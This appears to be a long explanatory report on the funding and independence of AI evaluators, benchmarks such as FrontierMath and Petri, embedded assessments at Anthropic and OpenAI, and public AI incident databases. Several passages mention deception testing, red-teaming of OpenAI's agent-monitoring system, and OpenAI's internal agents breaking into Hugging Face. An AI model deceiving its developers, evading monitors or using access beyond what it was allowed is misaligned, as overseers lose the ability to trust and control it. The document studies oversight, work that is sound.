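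The grades compare each system with a reference made from small open-weight models. A system that gives more than three times as many unsafe answers as the reference is "Poor", and one that gives between half and one and a half times as many is "Good". In the first round, Anthropic's Claude and smaller models from Google and Microsoft were "Very Good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o was "Good". The only "Poor" grade went to OLMo, a research model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI had not prepared for public use. OLMo's low grade therefore doesn't necessarily show that the grades favor the industry.

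Members have more influence over what the benchmark covers than over which models pass. AILuminate mostly tests what a chatbot will tell its user, so a model could get a high grade while deceiving its own developer. One clear advantage of a consortium is that if any single member leaves, it loses only that member's dues. The benchmark would be at risk only if many members left together, or if each waited for the others to pay for the next version.

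### Giving Petri away

In May 2026 Anthropic gave up control of Petri, its set of alignment tests, by handing development to Meridian Labs. In Petri, an auditor model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts for tendencies such as deception. Anthropic had used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI had made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

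Anthropic said that moving Petri to Meridian would keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that others would see its results as neutral. A competitor would have had good reason to distrust a bad score from Anthropic's own test, particularly because Anthropic decided what the judge model counted as misaligned. Meridian now makes that decision. Petri's users still run it themselves and decide what to publish, so a developer can withhold an embarrassing result.

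The announcement covers Petri's development but does not mention money. Anthropic compared the move to giving the Linux Foundation its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. The Linux Foundation collects dues from many companies, but Anthropic announced no comparable income for Petri. It may therefore have handed over the cost of maintenance along with control. Anthropic can't take back the published code, but if it isn't paying for maintenance, Meridian has to find someone else who will.

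### What OpenAI got for funding FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to create. The leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

Few people noticed what that support involved until January 2025, when a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about it. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and it could see most of the questions and solutions. Its agreement with Epoch had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Six mathematicians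 told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were not sure they would have contributed if they had known.

OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally. No public evidence shows that it broke this agreement. But a developer with access to a test can benefit without training on it, for example by choosing the model version that does best on the problems, an option OpenAI's competitors did not have.

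Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to be clearer with contributors from the start of future projects. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and held back 20 of Tier 4's 50 problems.

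A holdout of 50 problems can catch only fairly large effects. If a model scores 25% and its developer has seen the solutions to the other 250 problems, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. Luck alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points. But if access to the solutions lifted a score from 20% to 28%, the difference could easily pass for chance.

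In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing time and better supporting software, and that the two tests covered different sets of problems. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap is a good argument for having the maker of a benchmark run it, though these differences mean it is not evidence of cheating. OpenAI's ownership is harder to correct, because OpenAI would keep the problems it had commissioned, and their answers, even if it stopped paying.

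### Evaluators move into the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered outsiders much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

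Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for that work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation contract if it reports an unwelcome finding. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

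METR's arrangement looks stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

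A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). The agreements, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, give the evaluators quite different rights.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
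| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited to that review | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and approved employees, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
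| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | One report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. METR will set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms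 with a client that might buy it.

### How much can they tell the public?

The first detailed result came on 5 November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

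That reason is plausible, and it's also a safety reason, since people worry about faster progress elsewhere. Each company has a further reason to be careful because METR also works inside its competitors. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which they usually wouldn't with an ordinary company report. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

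At OpenAI, the restrictions cover more of the evaluators' everyday work. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such conditions as an essential part of the agreement. This right is useful, but a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm something may not be able to tell whether the matter was serious.

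Critics have focused on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reproduces the NPR report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

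Employees may be cautious even when the rules let them talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will have trouble learning things that aren't written down.

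Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also approve the members of some evaluation teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the objection. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval and that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish any results on internal-only models, although OpenAI's internal agents caused the summer's most serious incident when they broke into Hugging Face. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see those results.

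Evaluators also have limited time and staff. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A longer stay helps. Later in the autumn, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported on 22 October. OpenAI allowed that work and METR published it, so the current arrangements can produce findings that a company might not welcome.

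None of this binds a company that changes its mind. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is more important, because an AI company can remove its evaluator by letting a pilot expire, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

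But evaluators have negotiated more access and independence. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asked people not to call that work an audit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received. By October it could publish its conclusions about Anthropic without approval. Public pressure after the summer's incidents probably helped METR get that right, and the companies could grant less access and independence when the pressure fades.

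### The payments that evaluators refuse

METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of advanced models, though AI companies give it free access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. It is funded by donations, and lists among its supporters the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. It does not take donations given or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. An undated fundraising post by METR's founder in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* describes a looser rule, under which METR could accept gifts from such employees if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

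A strict funding rule reduces the money available for evaluation, because many of the people who care most about AI safety and can afford to support it work at AI companies. The rule still allows companies to help in kind, for example with free tokens. These are worth a lot to an organisation that runs long tests, and a company can withdraw them without breaking any contract. Open-weight models give METR a partial safeguard, because it can evaluate them without the developer's involvement, as it has done with several Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

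Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. This division seems reasonable, because the evaluators' salaries don't depend on what they find, and OpenAI pays the costs that its own secrecy creates. A nonprofit that had to pay for its own computing inside OpenAI would probably run fewer tests. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

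Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards and promote outside auditing. It doesn't plan to audit companies itself. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for its first two years. Its backers included Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products and would benefit from reliable audits. AVERI had also taken donations from current and former AI company employees below executive level, whereas METR's present rule excludes donations from current AI company employees. These gifts are less troubling than they would be for METR because AVERI doesn't judge individual models, but AVERI does help decide how strict an audit should be.

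Donations can support a few dozen specialists at a handful of companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation would need a viable business model. If every major release required a serious audit, developers would be the obvious ones to charge.

### A clearinghouse between the payer and the auditor

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would charge developers without letting them choose their own auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning auditors to audits. They also want the fee to help new auditing firms get started, since the market has few of them.

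Suppose four developers join and pay $5 million each. The clearinghouse spends $2 million of the $20 million on accreditation and quality checks, and the remaining $18 million funds six audits at $3 million each. When one of the developers has a new model ready, it notifies the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse excludes any accredited firm that has business with that developer and draws one at random from the five that remain. The developer has a one-in-five chance of getting the firm it would have chosen. The auditor receives $3 million whatever it concludes, and its future work depends on whether the clearinghouse thinks the audit was sound.

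If one developer leaves, the pool falls to $15 million, which still pays for four audits. No auditor loses its whole income, as it might if its only client cancelled a contract. But the auditors lose access to that developer's models, because an opt-in scheme can pool the money but leaves each company in control of access to its own systems. The developers with the most to hide are the least likely to join, unless customers, insurers or courts give them a reason. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme of private verifiers that offers developers greater legal clarity in exchange for taking part.

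A random draw also needs enough competent auditors. A firm that is good at biological tests may know little about deception, and after excluding firms with conflicts of interest, the clearinghouse might find only one suitable candidate. The scheme therefore needs funding for new firms. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to ensure that federal agencies can still oversee private auditors despite the Supreme Court's recent limits on the agencies' independence, but a federal clearinghouse would be as exposed to political pressure as CAISSI.

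The fee would not automatically support shared resources, because it buys an audit of one company's model. The auditors would all use the same frameworks and benchmarks and leave someone else to maintain them. In the example, the clearinghouse could raise $600,000 a year for maintenance by adding 3% to the fee. That is more than the £360,000 a year that Inspect Evals would have cost under its maintainers' 2025 budget.

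### What happened in other kinds of audit

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, because companies pay the accountants who check their books. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those accountants. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and they can't choose its inspectors. They still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a precedent for the proposed fee and oversight, but not for assigning evaluators to developers.

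Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect accountants who audited US-listed companies there, and Lamoreaux (2016) compared the auditors it could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The countries differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

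The problem persists. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. Inspectors focus on riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Staff at KPMG also obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised their work on some of them, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI developers would be similarly tempted to obtain a clearinghouse's hidden test questions.

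A compulsory fee gave the PCAOB a steady income but little political protection. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board and approves its budget. In July 2025 the PCAOB's chair resigned at the request of the commission's new chairman, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill that would have abolished the organisation. The PCAOB survived, but this suggests that fee funding alone would not have prevented CAISSI's changes of leadership.

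An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to testing random assignment. Factories there had chosen and paid the audit firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

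Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from repeated measurements.

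The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI, because evaluators have no agreed instrument for deception, whereas an engineer can measure the same chimney again with a second instrument. A clearinghouse could instead send a second team to repeat some of the first team's tests on the same version of a model. The developer would have to preserve that version and its surrounding software, and admit both teams. The law required Gujarat's factories to admit auditors, but Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators by agreement.

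## Who keeps the public record of AI incidents, and why do developers not contribute?

Evaluators working inside OpenAI or Anthropic see only what the company agrees to show, but editors of public incident databases don't need a developer's consent because they work from newspapers, court filings and other published sources. One of the best-known databases is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the US nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors learn of a failure only after it becomes public, and they seldom learn much about the cause.

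### From a bankruptcy motion to Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing lawyers noticed false citations and other errors in it, some of which an AI tool had invented. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter. News outlets reported it three days later, including Bloomberg Law in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

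Anyone can submit such an article to the AIID. The submitter enters its web address, title, author, date and full text, and adds an incident number if the database already covers the event. An editor then decides whether to include it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five conditions: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. False citations count as harm once a lawyer files them, because the court and the other parties have to deal with them. If a colleague had caught the errors in a draft, the AIID would normally have left the case out.

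Near harm has a narrow meaning here. An event qualifies if a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot's own safeguard stops it, because then the system worked as designed.

Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian all covered the apology. The AIID treats their articles as three reports of one event, Incident 1558, and dates it to the filing on 9 April instead of the day the news came out. A later fine or ruling would go into the same record. A separate event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm can become a "variant" of the first.

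The editor also labels each incident so that researchers can find comparable ones. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1558*, the parties that used the AI system include Sullivan & Cromwell, Dietderich, and the general classes "law firms" and "lawyers". The harmed parties include the court and the court-appointed liquidators. The developer is listed as "generative AI developers", a class that editors use when they don't know who made the tool. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to guess a developer from a law firm's client list.

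Software compares the texts of incidents and lists similar ones. For this incident, it listed a defamation case about search suggestions, a fatal Tesla crash and anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook, none of which would help a law firm avoid the same mistake. People still do most of the work of grouping reports into incidents. Because the number of reports keeps growing, *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to link new ones to existing incidents.

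Each AIID record is a careful summary of what the sources allege. The AIID does not investigate events itself, so an engineer often cannot learn from a record why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, where the recorded cause was "distributional bias". That label is enough to sort incidents into broad types, but fixing the system would require detailed data that only the developer and the organisation using the system have.

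### Two other collections

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automates nearly all of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. A third OpenAI model writes the summaries and merges similar entries.

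This takes far less labour than the AIID's method, and the monitor is much larger. But many incidents involve OpenAI's products, so its models help classify news about the company. Nothing suggests that this has biased the results. The OECD could check for bias by running a sample through another developer's model.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies the AIID's incidents by type of risk and severity. It collects none of its own and directs anyone with a new report to the AIID, so it makes the AIID's data more useful but doesn't fill any gaps in that data.

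| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submitted articles, court filings and social media posts | A commercial news service | The AIID |
| Method | Human editors | Language models | Classification by risk and severity |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | The AIID's incidents |
| Support | Grants, donations, partners and sponsors | The OECD, with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | A project at MIT |

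The sizes come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, co-wrote the paper, so its comparison of the two databases is well informed but not independent. Anyone can download the whole AIID, while the OECD lets users export only 100 results at a time from its database.

### What the news leaves out

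Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harmful event must pass through to reach a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it. The database then has to collect the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Differences in the chance of passing each stage compound. In an invented example, crashes of driverless taxis have a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and unfair refusals by a credit-scoring model have a 50% chance. The database would then contain 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the crashes but only 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of the refusals. If both were equally common, it would list 34 times as many crashes as refusals.

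No study can measure harms that nobody reported, but researchers broadly agree on which kinds are missing from incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, acknowledges that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from the child. Harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that a newspaper can report.

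Losses later in the process are easier to measure. *RiskNet* (2026) built a dataset of AI incidents from news reports and tested its software against labelled articles. When the software classified an article as describing a specific AI risk event, it was right 90% of the time, but it missed 24% of the articles that did describe one. The OECD uses different software, which may do better or worse.

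The AIID has human editors, but its coverage depends on what a small group of people happen to read. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 84% came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors who described their methods said they submitted articles they came across, although some searched for incidents or set up alerts.

Duplicates inflate incident counts. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, so a report on a lawsuit months later is likely to count as a new incident.

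Labels are uncertain too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that its researchers had an agreement score of 0.67 when they classified how each system had failed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Language models can label incidents faster, but not necessarily better. The AI Incident Database has described a tool that uses a language model to label incidents and records a reason for each decision, but the tool's developers say it still misclassifies some of them.

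### Why a count is not a rate

A rising number of incidents can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. A simple equation separates these:

C = E × h × r

The number of recorded incidents (C) is the product of exposure (E), or how often people use a system in a situation where it could cause the harm, the number of harmful events per exposure (h), and the share of those events that the database records (r). If C doubles, any of the other three may have doubled.

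Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
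| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of entries grew sixfold while the chatbots apparently became safer per conversation, though the total harm they caused still increased. If these estimates are right, the AIID also became about three and a half times as likely to record a harmful conversation, but 14 entries are too few to make that figure very reliable.

The estimates are shaky because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. These include the figure that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI's own assessment of how well its models responded. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had grown. Otherwise, the data were inconclusive.

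Comparing companies by their number of incidents is even riskier. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both have so many users that we would expect high counts even if their products were safer than average.

Editors' decisions also affect the count. They may record a deepfake campaign against hundreds of people as one incident, and add a second for a victim whose case is useful on its own. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the AIID's editors report that some kinds of incident have no clear boundaries and that uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers not to present counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported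 by the media* makes a more modest claim that news data can support. It measures attention by tracking how the share of coverage shifts among 14 themes.

### Who has paid for the AIID

McGregor began work on the database in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as universities and campaign groups. Companies provide 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy the rest, according to its report on 2025. Developers' money may therefore have indirectly supported the database in its early years, although companies' share of the revenue could have been different then. McGregor and others later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to maintain the database.

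In 2023 the Collaborative received a $100,000 grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, to maintain the database. In February 2024 it partnered with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. Under the partnership, announced in AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024), the institute would continue developing the code while the Collaborative remained responsible for the data. The institute wanted to use the database in its research on AI assessment and consumer safety, according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*.

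The AI Incident Database (AIID) had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). In November, its servers sent out enough data to copy the database nearly 80,000 times, or about 2,700 times a day. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle free of charge, and hosting costs jumped. McGregor suspects that some of the users were AI agents.

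The case for open data depends on each extra reader costing almost nothing to serve. That is true of a person who looks up a few incidents, but not of software that repeatedly downloads everything. The Collaborative could charge for heavy automated use without shutting out ordinary readers.

Besides hosting, McGregor listed the costs of adding and labelling incidents, maintaining the code, improving methods and building new collections. His inclusion of code maintenance suggests that UL's help did not cover all of that work. He gave no total, so a potential funder cannot tell how large the funding gap is.

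McGregor wrote that philanthropic money is not well suited to maintenance, and asked readers to contact him if he was wrong. He still hoped foundations would pay to extend the database. The Open Philanthropy grant is a counterexample because it was for maintenance, but it was a single grant for ongoing work. Donors rescued Inspect Evals in 2025, but its maintainers still needed a way to fund continuing maintenance.

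### What the sponsors get

For regular income, McGregor turned to companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Some of them were already spending money to reach the AIID's readers. A Google search for the database's web address returned a first page full of advertisements, so Google was earning money from the audience the AIID had attracted.

The Collaborative offered a small group of sponsors a one-year trial, led by Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks. Trustible (2026) plans to integrate the AIID's data into its product and to work with the Collaborative on research. Sponsors get early and guaranteed access to the data, can advertise the partnership, and have direct input into the database's development. The Collaborative needs to offer these benefits because a competitor of Trustible can build the same incidents into its own product without paying.

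Guaranteed access seems harmless, since a company whose product depends on the database should help pay for reliable servers. Early access does most readers little harm if the delay is short, because the underlying articles are already public. But the sponsors would get more for their money if everyone else waited longer, and McGregor's announcement doesn't specify how long the delay is.

Influence over development is more worrying. Compliance companies have less reason than AI developers to hide failures and, if anything, benefit when AI looks risky, because frightened customers buy more protection. The more likely problem is that their requests will gradually take up the editors' time. For example, a sponsor might ask for detailed labels on the legal costs of each incident. The labels would be accurate and useful to some researchers, but an editor who spent a month adding them would have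 a month less to look for wrongly refused welfare payments in countries where the sponsors have no customers.

The AIID has some protection against sponsors distorting its record. Its editors publish their rules, its sources are public, and its code carries an open-source licence, according to AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow*. If distortion began, another group could copy the record and continue it, if it could find editors. The Collaborative could also publish the length of the head start and a list of what each sponsor has asked for, which would take very little work.

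The model's greater weakness may be that few users will pay. In a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, 95% of 44 risk and safety professionals said they would use other people's analyses of incident trends if the methods were sound. Most had already discussed the project with the researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average. People who would use a free analysis also may not be willing to sponsor the database behind it.

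### Why developers stayed away

The AIID was meant to be one part of a larger network. McGregor chose the word "Collaborative" because he hoped that companies and governments would collect their own incidents and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and he mostly blames liability law.

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose an engineer writes in March that a chatbot mishandled 40 conversations about suicide because a safety filter stopped working in long chats. Other developers would need this information to check their own filters. But if a user dies in April and the family sues, the family could obtain the report through discovery and use it as evidence that the company knew about the fault.

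The legal risk has been growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits are pending. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. Companies still collect much of the information, but they record it as user complaints, bug reports and model flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm.

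McGregor has spent years asking companies for this data, so his explanation deserves weight, but he offers no survey of companies or internal documents to support it. Free riding could also explain why companies don't contribute, since a company that shares a careful analysis pays for work that also helps its competitors, even if nobody ever sues. Legal protection for confidential reports, as in aviation, should persuade companies to contribute if liability is the main obstacle, but they would still send very little if the main obstacle is free riding.

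OpenAI has published figures on suicidal conversations, so liability does not prevent all disclosure. But the figures were percentages, some given only as graphs or relative changes, and they are much less useful to a plaintiff than an account of why one conversation went wrong. This fits McGregor's explanation fairly well.

Careful developers would also benefit from better data. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor said that without good government statistics, the public will blame the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. Each developer would still prefer its competitors to report first.

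For now, McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He is working with Arcadia Impact on how to do this. In the invented example, the lawyers might replace the engineer's report with an instruction to test the filter in long conversations. This would make that company's chatbot safer, but the public could not see the work and other developers would learn nothing from it. It could also do the family serious harm by leaving it without the evidence it needs.

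### Starting with security

Governments could collect the incident data that companies won't share. US agencies already collect data on aviation accidents, harmful drug reactions and dangerous consumer products, but McGregor thinks AI incidents are politically harder because a public record of harms exposes powerful companies to lawsuits. The product safety agency had to fight for its authority to publish hazard data, and opponents still contest it. Companies and officials have shared information about software vulnerabilities with less conflict for decades, and both see a benefit. The CVE programme, for instance, gives each known flaw a public number.

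He therefore advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and add other kinds of incidents once they have the staff and systems. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, also starts with voluntary measures but covers more than security.

Focusing on security incidents would leave out most of the harm that AI does to ordinary people. The AIID's guide distinguishes security incidents, in which an attacker exploits a weakness in an AI system, from misuse and failure. A deepfake scam is misuse, because the software that made the video worked as intended. Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations and a chatbot's bad response to a suicidal teenager are failures. Booth reports that malicious uses of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, have grown faster than any other kind of incident, to eight times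 their 2022 level. A government could define security broadly enough to include scams, but it would then lose some of the political ease that made security an attractive focus.

A security scheme is also unlikely to broaden as McGregor hopes. He warns that security methods fit other kinds of incidents badly, and that forcing them together slows adoption. An agency that had built its forms, staff and contacts around software weaknesses would need different ones for discrimination or psychological harm, and the companies that now oppose a record of harms would still oppose it.

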